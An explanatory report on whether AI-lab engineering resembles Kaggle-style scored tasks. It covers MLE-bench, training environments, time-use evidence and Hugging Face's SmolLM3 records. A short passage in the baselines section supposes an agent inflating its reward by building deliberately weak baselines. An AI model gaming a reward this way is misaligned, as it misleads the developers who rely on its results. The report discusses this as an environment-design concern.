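# Does most machine learning engineering resemble Kaggle-style tasks?

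## What does the argument say?

Machine learning engineering is the practical work of building AI systems, which includes preparing data, training models, running experiments and maintaining the finished systems. AI companies are giving a growing part of this work to agents, language models that act over many steps by writing code, running it and reading the results. Agents get better at the work partly by practising on problems that a program can grade. Many of these problems resemble contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, and so do some of the benchmarks developers use to report their agents' progress.

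One defence of training AI agents on competition-style problems is that engineers in AI labs already spend their days on similar work, so an agent that gets better at competitions also gets better at the job. This responds to the worry that an agent that practises on such problems and then does well on a similar test may have improved at little besides the test. The defence combines several claims, some of which are much easier to believe than others.

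### How a Kaggle competition works

The host of a competition, often a company or a research group, writes a description of the problem, supplies a dataset and picks a metric, the formula that turns a competitor's predictions into a score. In a well-known exercise for newcomers, the dataset is a list of passengers on the Titanic, with their age, sex and ticket class. Competitors are told whether some of the passengers survived and predict whether the rest did. The metric is the share of these predictions that are correct.

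Held-back examples like these make up the test set. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, a section of a handbook for competitors, explains that Kaggle divides this set in two in a normal contest. One part feeds a public leaderboard, visible to everybody during the contest. The other stays hidden and decides the final ranking, on the private leaderboard. Competitors can often submit up to five entries a day, so someone who keeps adjusting a model until its public score rises may end up fitting the quirks of the public rows, which scoring on the hidden part then reveals.

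Top finishers get medals, and the cut-offs depend on the number of teams. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the thresholds. In a contest with 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold, the top 100 get at least silver and the top 200 get at least bronze. With fewer than 100 teams, the top 40% get at least bronze.

Competitors do real work, but the host decides before the contest opens what to predict, whether the data suit the question and whether the metric measures anything worthwhile. In this report, a scored task is any task in which somebody has fixed the question, the data and the metric in advance, and a program grades the result. A Kaggle-style task is a scored task set up as a competition, with a description, a dataset, a metric, a hidden test set and a ranking.

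### What a training environment is

A training environment is a task with a sandbox to work in and an automatic grader. Developers use environments for reinforcement learning, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and the startups that supply them. The model attempts the task using a set of allowed actions, such as running code or searching documents. The grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. A typical environment contains a code repository with a bug and a set of failing tests. The model edits the files, the grader runs the tests, and the model earns the reward if they pass.

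Practice problems look like contests largely because of the grader. Some widely used algorithms learn by comparing several attempts at the same task, so they learn nothing if every attempt gets the same score. For this reason, several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. Developers therefore look for problems that come with a score, and Kaggle has thousands, along with the data and human rankings.

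In *MLE-Dojo*, Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a training environment from more than 200 Kaggle competitions, with 150 for training and 50 for evaluation. They said that the tasks reflect realistic engineering such as data processing, hyperparameter tuning and debugging. Sixty-eight of the competitions came from MLE-bench, a benchmark for grading agents, and every task uses the MLE-bench format. An agent trained there doesn't see the 50 evaluation competitions in advance, but it practices on 150 others of the same kind.

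Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects that something like this happens across the industry, mostly by accident. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that researchers want a new model to look good on the standard tests at release, so they ask what training would help with those tests. This was his guess at why models in late 2025 scored high on tests but were less useful than their scores suggested.

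### How OpenAI built MLE-bench

MLE-bench makes an explicit claim about what Kaggle contests represent. In 2024, the OpenAI team started from a list of 5,673 completed competitions and dropped those set up by ordinary users, which Kaggle vets less strictly, leaving 586. They checked these by hand for relevance to modern machine learning engineering, and removed any contest whose grading they couldn't reproduce or whose data they couldn't sensibly divide again into training and test sets. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each remaining contest. The team kept 75, plus seven more for people developing agents.

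The team judged that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of the 75 contests in under two hours, 38 in two to ten hours, and 15 in more than ten, excluding the time a computer spends training the models. Kaggle often keeps its test answers secret even after a contest ends, so in those cases the team made new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. An agent gets up to 24 hours per contest and submits a file of predictions. A program scores the file and finds where it would have ranked on the private leaderboard. The main measure is the share of attempts that would have won any medal. That is a demanding standard over 75 contests, since only nine people had ever won medals in that many. The best agent at launch scored 16.9%, and The Decoder reports that the top score has risen since.

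Chan and colleagues wrote that the 75 tasks reflect the core "day-to-day skills" of engineers at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models. This claim rests on the judgment of the engineers who screened the tasks. Their judgment is some evidence because they know the job, but it is not a study of how lab staff spend their time. Chan and colleagues also concede that real AI research often lacks even a clear problem statement.

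They also tested whether memorisation was inflating the scores, since Kaggle's winners publish their solutions and a model may have read them. When they rewrote all 75 descriptions to disguise which contest each came from, GPT-4o won medals at a rate of 8.4%, compared with 8.5% on the original descriptions. That is decent evidence that GPT-4o wasn't reciting solutions. It has little bearing on a later model that has trained on 150 similar contests, because the worry there is that the model's skills are narrow, which could be true even if it hasn't memorised any answers.

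### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the defence goes like this:

1. Most of the work in an AI lab is routine engineering. Staff clean data and build baselines, the simple or standard methods against which they compare a new one. They run hyperparameter sweeps, which means training the same model under many settings to find the best, and ablations, which means removing or changing one component to see what it contributes.
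2. Routine engineering has the form of a scored task.
3. Practice on scored tasks builds the ability that routine engineering uses.

Therefore a score that an agent gains through such practice is skill and not inflation.

Nobody seems to have defended this whole argument in print. It combines claims that different people have made for different purposes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closest. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he estimated at least a 60% chance that AI research and development with no human involvement will happen by the end of 2028. According to The Decoder, he based this mainly on benchmark trends, including MLE-bench. Basing a forecast on benchmarks assumes that the scores measure something real. But Clark was forecasting automation, not defending how developers train for the tests.

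The best-known source for the premise that most lab work is routine is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that Clark co-wrote. It estimates that setting direction is a "single-digit fraction" of the work and that the rest is execution, which Anthropic's model Claude can increasingly handle. A reader who commented on Clark's piece in his newsletter, Import AI, had nearly the opposite impression, saying that the best researchers he or she knows spend perhaps 20% of their time on execution and 80% on choosing what to execute. Both numbers are impressions, and they may not conflict, since the first describes a company's whole workload and the second describes only how the best researchers spend their time.

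The premise about form is harder to source than it looks. Chan and colleagues say that contests exercise skills which engineers use on the job. The argument needs the converse, that the tasks on the job are like contests. Every skill in a Kaggle contest could be useful at work while most tasks at work arrive with no metric and no clean data. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, came closer to the required claim in May 2025. He told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that machine learning research is in some respects one of the easier things to train a model on, because it has "a very well-defined objective function. Did the loss go down?" (The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are.)

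Some lab work does resemble Kaggle-style tasks. With each new release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But somebody at Anthropic had to write the task, choose speed as the metric and decide which checks would count, so the example doesn't show how much of the work comes with a metric and checks already defined.

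Whether practice builds ability depends on how models learn, and only experiments can settle it. Douglas was optimistic that it does. He thought that once a model could implement a good researcher's ideas, developers could give it research problems with feedback and it would develop an intuition for discovery. He compared reinforcement learning at the time to the days of GPT-2, when a model was good mostly at whatever its developers had tuned it for, and he expected the narrowness to fade with more computing power, as it had with GPT-4. His colleague Trenton Bricken said in the same conversation that one habit learned this way, abandoning a failing approach and trying another, wasn't yet generalising very well.

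Even if every premise is true, the conclusion goes slightly too far. If practice builds ability, some of a gain in score is skill, but not necessarily all of it. The question is how much is skill and how much is inflation. For example, an agent might gain 20 points on a benchmark, five from better engineering and 15 from knowing how Kaggle contests tend to go.

### Three conclusions that people run together

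The defence of training on contests often travels with bigger claims, and they don't stand or fall together.

One claim is that Kaggle-style work takes up most of the working hours in an AI lab. This assumes that most of those hours go to routine work and that routine work has the form of a scored task. The Kaggle-style share of routine work must also be large enough to make up more than half of all hours. The claim doesn't depend on how agents learn, so it could be true of a lab that had never trained one.

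A stronger conclusion is that this same work drives most AI progress. The three premises don't establish this, because engineers can spend most of their time on work that contributes little to the result. The conclusion also requires that progress come mostly from the accumulation of small steps, which Anthropic argues separately. The difference between the two claims is clear in an exchange under Clark's essay, where Clark and a commenter he greets as Herbie hardly disagreed about routine work. Herbie agreed that models would automate much of junior researchers' work within a few years, but expected only a modest overall speedup if the models lacked creative insight. Clark replied that he was very confident about engineering, but that there was little evidence that models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas. He added that even in the pessimistic case, firms would move faster with less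 labour.

The most ambitious conclusion is that training on scored tasks produces general ability. It rests entirely on the premise about practice, and needs a far stronger version of that premise than the defence does. If routine engineering already resembles a contest, the defence only needs skills gained in contests to transfer to similar work, whereas general ability requires transfer to different work. The resemblance between contests and routine engineering doesn't support this broader transfer, because the more alike they are, the less an agent's success at the engineering shows about what it could do elsewhere. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research and development wouldn't be sufficient for superintelligence, which is compatible with agents being excellent at the routine work.

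The gains on MLE-bench could be mostly real even if the claims about progress and general ability are false, so a critic who refutes either of those claims has not refuted the defence of those gains.

### The opposing view

Critics mainly argue that research advances when somebody frames a problem well, and that a scored task comes already framed. Framing a problem means deciding what question to ask, what data to use and what result would count as success. They also point to research taste, the judgment about which problems and experiments are worth doing, which results to trust and when to stop. An agent can win Kaggle contests without deciding whether the problems were worth solving. Herbie grants that one can treat AI research as a search problem and apply large amounts of computing power to it, but the space of possible ideas is enormous and creativity is a very powerful shortcut through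 it. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who likewise doubts that AI systems will come to improve themselves "simply by hill climbing at scale", meaning by repeatedly searching for small changes that raise a score. He is also very open to the possibility that the limits on judgment and creativity will shift quickly.

Sutskever's objection is more serious, because it casts doubt on the premise about practice even for fairly ordinary work. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One spends 10,000 hours on competitive programming, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other spends 100 hours, also does very well, and moves on. Both men thought the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme. The analogy is slightly loaded,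 since the second student was talented before practicing at all. But if it holds, an agent could train on hundreds of contests, win medals without cheating and still disappoint the engineers who work with it.

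## What do people who build AI models spend their time on?

The defence of competition-style training starts from the premise that most of the work in an AI lab is routine engineering. Logs of how lab staff spend their hours would test this directly, but no frontier lab seems to have published any. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that included researchers from frontier companies, found limited data even on which activities make up AI research and development.

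Several people have proposed collecting time-use data. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, suggested recording researchers' screens. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track how researchers divide their time, but they note that someone still has to develop the software. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, includes time-use data in its research plans. For now the evidence is indirect and includes no counts of hours.

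### Epoch's list of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks. Their standard tool is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations. Its entry for computer research scientists is probably the closest match to an AI researcher. That entry starts with analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

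Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho wanted something finer. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June by a research group that tracks trends in AI, they listed more than sixty tasks at frontier labs, which they had found by reviewing earlier studies and brainstorming. The tasks fall into six categories:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources
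- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the systems that serve models to users
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and other people's work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions

The authors rated each task from 0 to 5 for how much they think current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and combines the pieces. A 5 means AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The authors call the ratings "quite subjective", and Epoch AI notes that the post gives their views, not necessarily the organisation's.

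The share of tasks under Build and Run doesn't show how much of the job is routine, because one task might take a week and another ten minutes. The authors also split the work into more tasks where they thought taste was involved, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will do that work. Counting tasks would therefore exaggerate how much of the job is judgment. The ratings don't help either, since a task can be dull and still hard to automate.

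Epoch's list is useful mainly because it includes work that the usual examples, such as data cleaning and ablations, leave out. The Run category alone includes monitoring training runs for problems, keeping large computer clusters working, and preventing outages in the models customers use.

### What OpenAI's agents write

In September 2026, OpenAI applied Epoch's categories to the coding agents that its research staff use. It measured the agents' output in each category in tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. The results, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), seem to support the premise. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

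This evidence doesn't settle the question, mainly because token counts can be a poor measure of hours worked. An agent may write thousands of lines of code to set up one experiment, while a team may argue for a week about whether to drop a project and produce a single sentence, or no tokens at all if they argue in a meeting room.

A bigger problem with treating the agents' work as a sample of the lab's work is that researchers choose what to hand over, and they choose tasks that agents do well. OpenAI describes its system as a research intern that carries out well-defined tasks, while people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. So planning would account for few of the agents' tokens even if researchers spent half their day on it.

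The count also gives more weight to the habits of heavy users. In mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of tokens a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. That is reasonable for describing the organisation's whole workload, but it makes it harder to tell how scientists' work differs from engineers'.

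Agents may also change how people spend the hours that remain. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less time than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. METR (2026) used a simulation game to explore what such a job would feel like. Players did research with imaginary agents far stronger than those of the time. They spent all their time understanding results when a task was well within the agents' abilities, and all of it checking the agents' work when a task was near the limit. The main game had three players, so it is closer to a thought experiment than to a study. Still, it shows how the tokens spent on writing code could rise while the hours people spend on it fall.

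OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell. So troubleshooting was common enough to need regular sessions, and agents seem to have taken over some of it.

Token usage shows that a frontier lab has an enormous amount of coding, troubleshooting and run monitoring to delegate to agents. Some of that work may be done only because agents made it easier. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, though the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

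### What researchers said before agents took over the coding

Owen's interviews describe the job as it was in 2024, when people still wrote most of the code themselves. He spoke with eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop either large language models at frontier labs or leading open-source models. The others worked on areas such as new architectures and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

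Six of the eight stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses are extremely important. Their descriptions suggest that these activities take little dedicated time, although Owen warns that the boundary with other work is unclear. All eight said that engineering and debugging could take a lot of time.

The few numbers participants gave vary widely. Owen asked what would change if an agent could implement and run well-defined experiments without help. One participant, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, said it would automate 60% of their time. Sparse attention reduces the computation language models need by having them compare fewer pairs of words. Another participant said the agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project", which is a few per cent at most. Five of the eight were broadly optimistic and three pessimistic. Another participant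 said debugging takes up 70% of coding time, if it includes everything that happens after the code first fails to work.

These are guesses from memory, and people may be poor judges of how they spend their working days. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had raised the value of their work, its own staff gave lower answers than any other group it studied. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps. The survey was about productivity, not hours, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a figure like 60%.

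A more basic difficulty is that engineering and research happen in the same hour. When someone implementing a new architecture gets a strange result, they guess at a cause, run a small test and guess again. They would log this as debugging on a timesheet, but it has the same steps as a research project. Two participants described engineering that wasn't routine. One said that when nobody has done a thing before, writing the code yourself and noticing each decision is part of doing the research well. The other had worked out how a chip's hardware was designed in order to write faster code for it.

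Some of the job is neither engineering nor setting direction. Six participants talked about the importance of communication, mostly informal discussion within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work. Anthropic's estimate divides the work into setting direction and execution. If discussion and reading count as execution, then execution is a broader category than routine engineering.

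### Scientists, engineers and managers

The answer also depends on the job. Toner and colleagues distinguish the two main research jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep them from crashing, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, and collect or generate data. The jobs overlap a good deal, and one of Owen's participants said most positions in AI combine research and engineering, whatever the title.

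How people spend their time also depends on their seniority and the scale of their experiments. Owen's more senior participants spent less time on engineering because they had moved towards managing other researchers. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those involved in large experiments found running them a significant challenge. One of them kept a big spreadsheet of every planned training job and when it was supposed to run.

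Because jobs differ this much, even a lab with many star researchers could spend most of its time on execution. Suppose a third of its staff spent 20% of their time on execution, the figure the Import AI commenter gave for the best researchers, and the other two thirds spent 80%. The lab as a whole would spend 60% of its time on execution. That share would fall below half only if star researchers made up more than half the staff.

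### Ordinary companies

Outside the frontier labs, a machine learning engineer is more likely to look after a model that a business already uses, such as one that flags fraud or ranks search results. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of such engineers, divides their work into four tasks. Engineers collect and label data. They experiment with models and features, the inputs they compute from raw data. They evaluate a new version and deploy it, sometimes to a small share of users at first, and keep records in case they need to undo the change. Then they monitor it and respond when something breaks.

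*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), another interview study, cites earlier research in which preparing data takes up to 80% of practitioners' time, a figure that often comes up in discussions of this work. The engineers in the study spent a smaller share of their time on it, because larger organisations have separate data engineering teams. Their data pipelines ran on a schedule, often with a step that retrained the model whenever new data arrived. The engineers still had to investigate alerts about data quality, manage complicated combinations of models and hand-written rules, and debug many different kinds of rare errors.

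The 80% figure may be true of one person's job and badly wrong for a colleague's, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the work is routine at a whole company, let alone at a frontier lab. The interviews are more informative about the product side of a lab. OpenAI and Anthropic also run products with very large numbers of users, and they need people to keep those products working.

### One model's training record

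Published papers usually describe the experiments that worked. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, is unusual in also covering the rest. The company recorded the computing used to pretrain SmolLM3, a small model by current standards, with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The computing is measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for one hour.

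| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 | 63% |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 | 16% |
| Ablations for mid-training, a later stage | 192 | 10 | 46,080 | 11% |
| Restart and debugging | 384 / 192 | 3 / 4 | 46,080 | 11% |

Ablations took about 26% of the computing and recovery from failure about 11%. The team ran more than 100 ablations. In a typical one, they trained a one-billion-parameter model for about a day and a half on eight GPUs. They adopted a change only if it improved the model, or brought another benefit, such as speed, without unacceptable harm. The failure came after training on a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens, when the team ran into an unexpected problem with scaling and had to restart the main run.

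This is good evidence that ablations are a large part of building a model, but weaker evidence about how people spend their time. The ablations used 42% as many GPU-hours as the main run. The gap was smaller in days, 25 against 30, because the ablations ran on half as many chips. (Elsewhere in the playbook, Hugging Face gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations instead of 15, which would make both totals 30 days.) Neither measure tracks engineers' working time. GPUs run overnight without anyone at work, and an ablation that takes ten minutes to launch may have taken a week to think of.

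Hugging Face considers that thinking very important, though such decisions would take up few working hours. It warns in its playbook that perfect ablations on irrelevant choices waste as much compute as sloppy ablations on important ones, and that many training projects failed because someone decided to train a model they didn't need.

The SmolLM3 team also had advantages that a frontier lab may lack, since it was building a fairly standard design and already had a recipe that worked for a smaller model. A lab training at a scale nobody has tried before may spend more on failures, or on small experiments to avoid them. The record also stops at pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, where labs now spend much of their effort.

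### How large is the routine share?

Engineering probably takes up most of the working hours at frontier labs, or did until agents arrived. Owen's interviews and Anthropic's own impression both support this. For a whole lab, the evidence is consistent with a share anywhere from 60 to 90%, and nothing published narrows that range much.

Routine engineering is only part of engineering. If engineering takes 75% of the hours, and a third of that is hard diagnosis of the kind Owen's participants described, then routine engineering takes 50%, just short of the majority the premise requires. With less engineering and the same amount of diagnosis, the share falls to 40%. If nearly all of the debugging is straightforward, it could be 85%. The premise is more likely true than false, but these estimates vary too much to support much confidence in it.

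The answer also depends on whether "most of the work" means people's hours or everything the lab gets done. Staff may now spend more of their day reading results and checking code, in which case routine work is a falling share of human hours. It is probably a rising share of all the lab's work, including what agents do, since OpenAI's agents work three days for every human day and do almost no high-level planning. The defence is about what agents will do on the job, so it needs only the claim about the lab's total work, and on that reading the premise looks fairly strong.

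But if the claim is true, it is largely because of work that its usual examples leave out. The people Owen interviewed mentioned datasets and experiments, but the time-consuming work they described was mostly writing code, debugging it, and monitoring training runs.

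## Which routine tasks have the form of a competition?

The defence works only if routine engineering both fills most of a lab's day and has the form of a scored task. The easiest way to check the second condition is to compare each task with a Kaggle contest, which has five relevant features: a given question, given data, a fixed metric, fast feedback and a hidden test. The metric is fixed in the strong sense that a better score always means a better entry. Competitors get feedback within minutes or hours by scoring an attempt on the public leaderboard or on examples they set aside.

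Here is a rough comparison for seven routine tasks, as lab staff usually meet them.

| Task | Given question | Given data | Fixed metric | Fast feedback | Hidden test | What a good result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | The best setting |
| Building a baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | A strong, fair opponent |
| Ablation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | An accurate estimate of a difference |
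| Debugging | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | The cause and a fix |
| Run monitoring | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | A healthy training run |
| Data cleaning | Partly | No | No | No | No | Data fit for their purpose |
| Writing evaluations | No | No | No | No | No | A test that measures the right thing |

### Sweeps

A hyperparameter sweep most resembles a competition, because the engineer is looking for the best validation score, which is measured on examples held back from training. Hugging Face ran a sweep on a one-billion-parameter test model with four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. The highest rate, 0.05, ruined the run almost immediately. At the lowest, 0.0001, the model learned too slowly, and the two rates in between did about equally well. A program could run a sweep like this and pick the best rate without any help.

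Even so, the team chose a learning rate of 0.0002 for SmolLM3 itself, although 0.0003 had done slightly better in short tests. It chose the lower rate because the higher one was more likely to become unstable during a month of training, which the short tests couldn't measure.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* is a version of a chapter from the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* by Godbole, Dahl and colleagues (2023). It advises engineers to spend most of their time learning how the problem behaves, and comparatively little raising the validation score. Knowing the best learning rate isn't very useful, because it may change when someone changes another part of the system. Knowing which settings matter and which ones need adjusting together is more useful. Once engineers understand that, Google recommends a last stage that is effectively a competition, in which an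 automated search tool gets as large a budget as possible to find the single best configuration.

Google's guide mentions Kaggle only once, as an example of when to train on the validation data. Adding that data to the training set at the end of a project and retraining gives the model more to learn from. Google considers this appropriate only if nobody will develop the model further for the same task, as in a one-time Kaggle competition. A lab that did this would have no validation data left for testing its next change.

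### Ablations

An ablation often runs on the same code and data as a sweep, but it is meant to measure how much difference a component makes. Finding that the component makes no difference is still a successful result, even though no score has improved.

Hugging Face compared two schedules for changing the learning rate during training. The usual one lowers the rate along a cosine curve, so the team has to decide in advance how long training will last. The other holds the rate steady and lowers it only near the end, which makes it easy to extend a run. The team adopted the second schedule because it was more flexible and performed about as well, although the switch would have gained nothing in a contest.

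The two purposes also call for different numbers of runs. Suppose one variant of a model scores 0.4 points higher than another, and repeated runs of the same variant, which differ only in their random starting point, have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A competitor submits the higher-scoring variant. This is a sensible bet, because a variant that really is 0.4 points better will come out ahead in a single pair of runs about 71% of the time.

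A researcher who wants to know whether the change helps needs more evidence. With *n* runs of each variant, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far off the estimate is likely to be) is

0.5 × √(2/*n*).

A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors. For a gap of 0.4, the standard error must then be at most 0.2, which takes 13 runs of each variant. The researcher therefore needs 26 runs, where the competitor needed two. Even with 26, a real gap of 0.4 would pass the threshold only about half the time, because the measured gap will often be smaller than 0.4. An 80% chance of passing takes about 25 runs of each variant.

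Measuring the variation between runs quickly uses a lot of compute. A typical small ablation at Hugging Face takes about 288 GPU-hours, so 26 of them would take about 7,500, more than a tenth of what the team used for all its pretraining ablations. Google accepts that measuring this variation sometimes takes too many resources and warns against demanding complete certainty. Working researchers therefore often behave more like Kaggle competitors than a statistics textbook would recommend.

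Luck still helps a competitor more than a researcher. A contest grades the predictions of one trained model, so the competitor benefits if a lucky starting point made that model better. A researcher is usually testing a recipe that colleagues will run again from a different starting point, perhaps at a much larger scale, so the luck won't carry over.

An ablation could still be made into a scored task. Somebody could run each variant many times to measure the difference precisely, then grade an agent on how closely it estimates that difference with a small budget. This would reward the right skill, but the task would differ from raising a metric as far as possible, and somebody would have to pay for all the runs first.

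### Baselines

Building a baseline resembles entering a contest because the engineer is trying to get a good score. Unlike a contestant, a researcher comparing a new method with the baseline should make the baseline strong, even though this makes the new method look worse, because beating a badly tuned baseline proves very little. When engineers test whether an added technique helps, Google advises them to tune the learning rate as carefully for the version without it as for the version with it.

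Uneven tuning can make a new method look better than a baseline when it isn't. Suppose the two are equally good, and scores again vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If a researcher tries 20 equally good settings of the new method but only one of the baseline, the highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the true level, so the new method will appear to win by about 0.9 points on average. That is more than twice the gap that took 26 runs to check.

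Rerunning the winning setting would reveal the problem, and Google suggests doing so before adopting a change. A contest's hidden test also gives some protection, but no contest requires anyone to give the baseline another 19 tries.

Chan and colleagues pointed out in a presentation on MLE-bench that trying many times and keeping the best attempt is a good strategy when a metric is automatic. OpenAI's o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of contests when it had eight attempts at each, about twice its rate with a single attempt. That figure holds only if somebody can tell which attempt was best, which isn't always easy. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest, its medal count sometimes fell over time because the software managing its attempts submitted the wrong one.

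A training environment could strengthen the incentive to build weak baselines. If it rewarded an agent for how far a new method beat a baseline the agent had built itself, the agent could get more reward by building a weak one. The designer can avoid this by supplying the baseline, but then the agent gets no practice at building one.

### Data cleaning

Data cleaning, the first item on the defence's list of routine work, is largely missing from MLE-bench. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they selected contests with clean, well-documented datasets and clear metrics, whereas in real AI research, working out the data and the metric is often part of the problem. Their screening rules made this hard to avoid, because a contest's description had to be complete enough to work from, its training and test data had to come from the same distribution, and the contest couldn't require data from other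 websites. These rules are reasonable for a fair benchmark, but each removes a difficulty that engineers face at work.

The benchmark still tests some data skills. Chan and colleagues mention preparing large datasets that combine different kinds of material, and one contest has about seven million training examples, which take real work to get into usable form.

Competitions are a poor way to learn when to distrust the labels. If the host's labels contain a consistent error, the hidden test set probably contains it too, so a competitor who corrects the training labels may lose points. An engineer whose model will be used in practice wants the labels corrected.

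Choosing training data for a language model is further still from a contest, because no single score determines the best choice. Hugging Face began its experiments for SmolLM3 with 25% code in the training data, following earlier research that found code improves other abilities too. Scores on English benchmarks fell significantly. With 10% code, they were no better than with none, but the team kept the 10% because it wanted a model that could write code. In earlier projects, it had also tried algorithms that choose the proportions automatically, and they did no better than careful manual experiments.

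Sholto Douglas's test for machine learning research, whether the loss went down, doesn't help much here. Hugging Face notes that a model trained on Wikipedia gets a lower loss than one trained on web pages because the text is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Losses also aren't comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. Loss is a well-defined objective for a given dataset and tokeniser, but choosing those is part of the job.

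### Debugging and monitoring

Debugging has the same form as a scored task when the bug comes with failing tests, but somebody has to write those tests. When Hugging Face launched the main training run for SmolLM3, the team had only symptoms to work from, with no failing tests.

Within hours of the launch, the number of tokens processed per second fell sharply. The team noticed that the drops coincided with slow disk reads and found that its shared storage was removing parts of the 24-terabyte dataset to make room for other files. It copied the data onto every machine, but the drops continued. They also appeared on each machine the team tested alone, which ruled out faulty hardware. They shrank when the team planned a shorter run, which pointed to the data loader, the software that feeds data to the model. It was building an index that grew with the planned length of the run. The team replaced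 the data loader, and the loss became noisier because the new one read long documents straight through instead of shuffling the pieces.

The bug that forced the restart was harder to see. The loss was still falling and benchmark scores were still rising, but the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team had already tested nearly every difference between the two models. One exception was that the new model was split across two GPUs because it didn't fit on one. The team trained a small model with and without the split, and the split version did worse. The two parts had been starting from the same random numbers instead of different ones, which took a few lines of code to fix.

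Many debugging problems become scored tasks only after someone has nearly solved them. Anyone could now turn this bug into a good exercise by giving an agent the faulty code and a test that compares the split and unsplit versions, but thinking of that test was most of the work of debugging.

Designers of training environments can plant a bug, show the agent only the symptoms, and grade it on whether training recovers. Such a task could closely resemble the job, though it wouldn't look much like Kaggle. Debugging therefore supports the case for scored tasks in general better than the case for training on competitions.

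Some run monitoring consists of checking fixed thresholds. Hugging Face expected between 13,500 and 14,000 tokens per second, treated any lasting deviation as a warning, and set up automatic alerts for faulty hardware. None of these measures would have caught the bug with the random numbers. The team found it because it had kept checkpoints of the earlier model and could compare the new model with them at the same stage of training.

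The team then had to decide whether to discard a trillion tokens' worth of training. In a contest, the team would have learned afterwards which choice scored better, but here it never saw how the abandoned run would have ended.

### Writing evaluations

Writing an evaluation fits the form of a competition worst, because the engineer has to produce the metric. Hugging Face dropped one benchmark from its ablations because the scores were too noisy. It also found that models early in training are bad at choosing between answers labelled A, B, C and D, so it measured the probability the model assigned to each answer instead, adjusting for length so that short answers had no advantage. Mistakes in such choices could have misdirected more than a hundred ablations without lowering any scores.

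Chan and colleagues faced similar problems when they built MLE-bench. For a contest on New York taxi fares, setting aside the usual tenth of the training data would have made the new test set 100 times larger than the original, so they used a smaller share. They also had to write grading code for every contest and check that sample entries scored about the same on the new test set as on the original. Building the benchmark took a lot of machine learning engineering, little of which resembled the benchmark's tasks.

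### One GPU for a day

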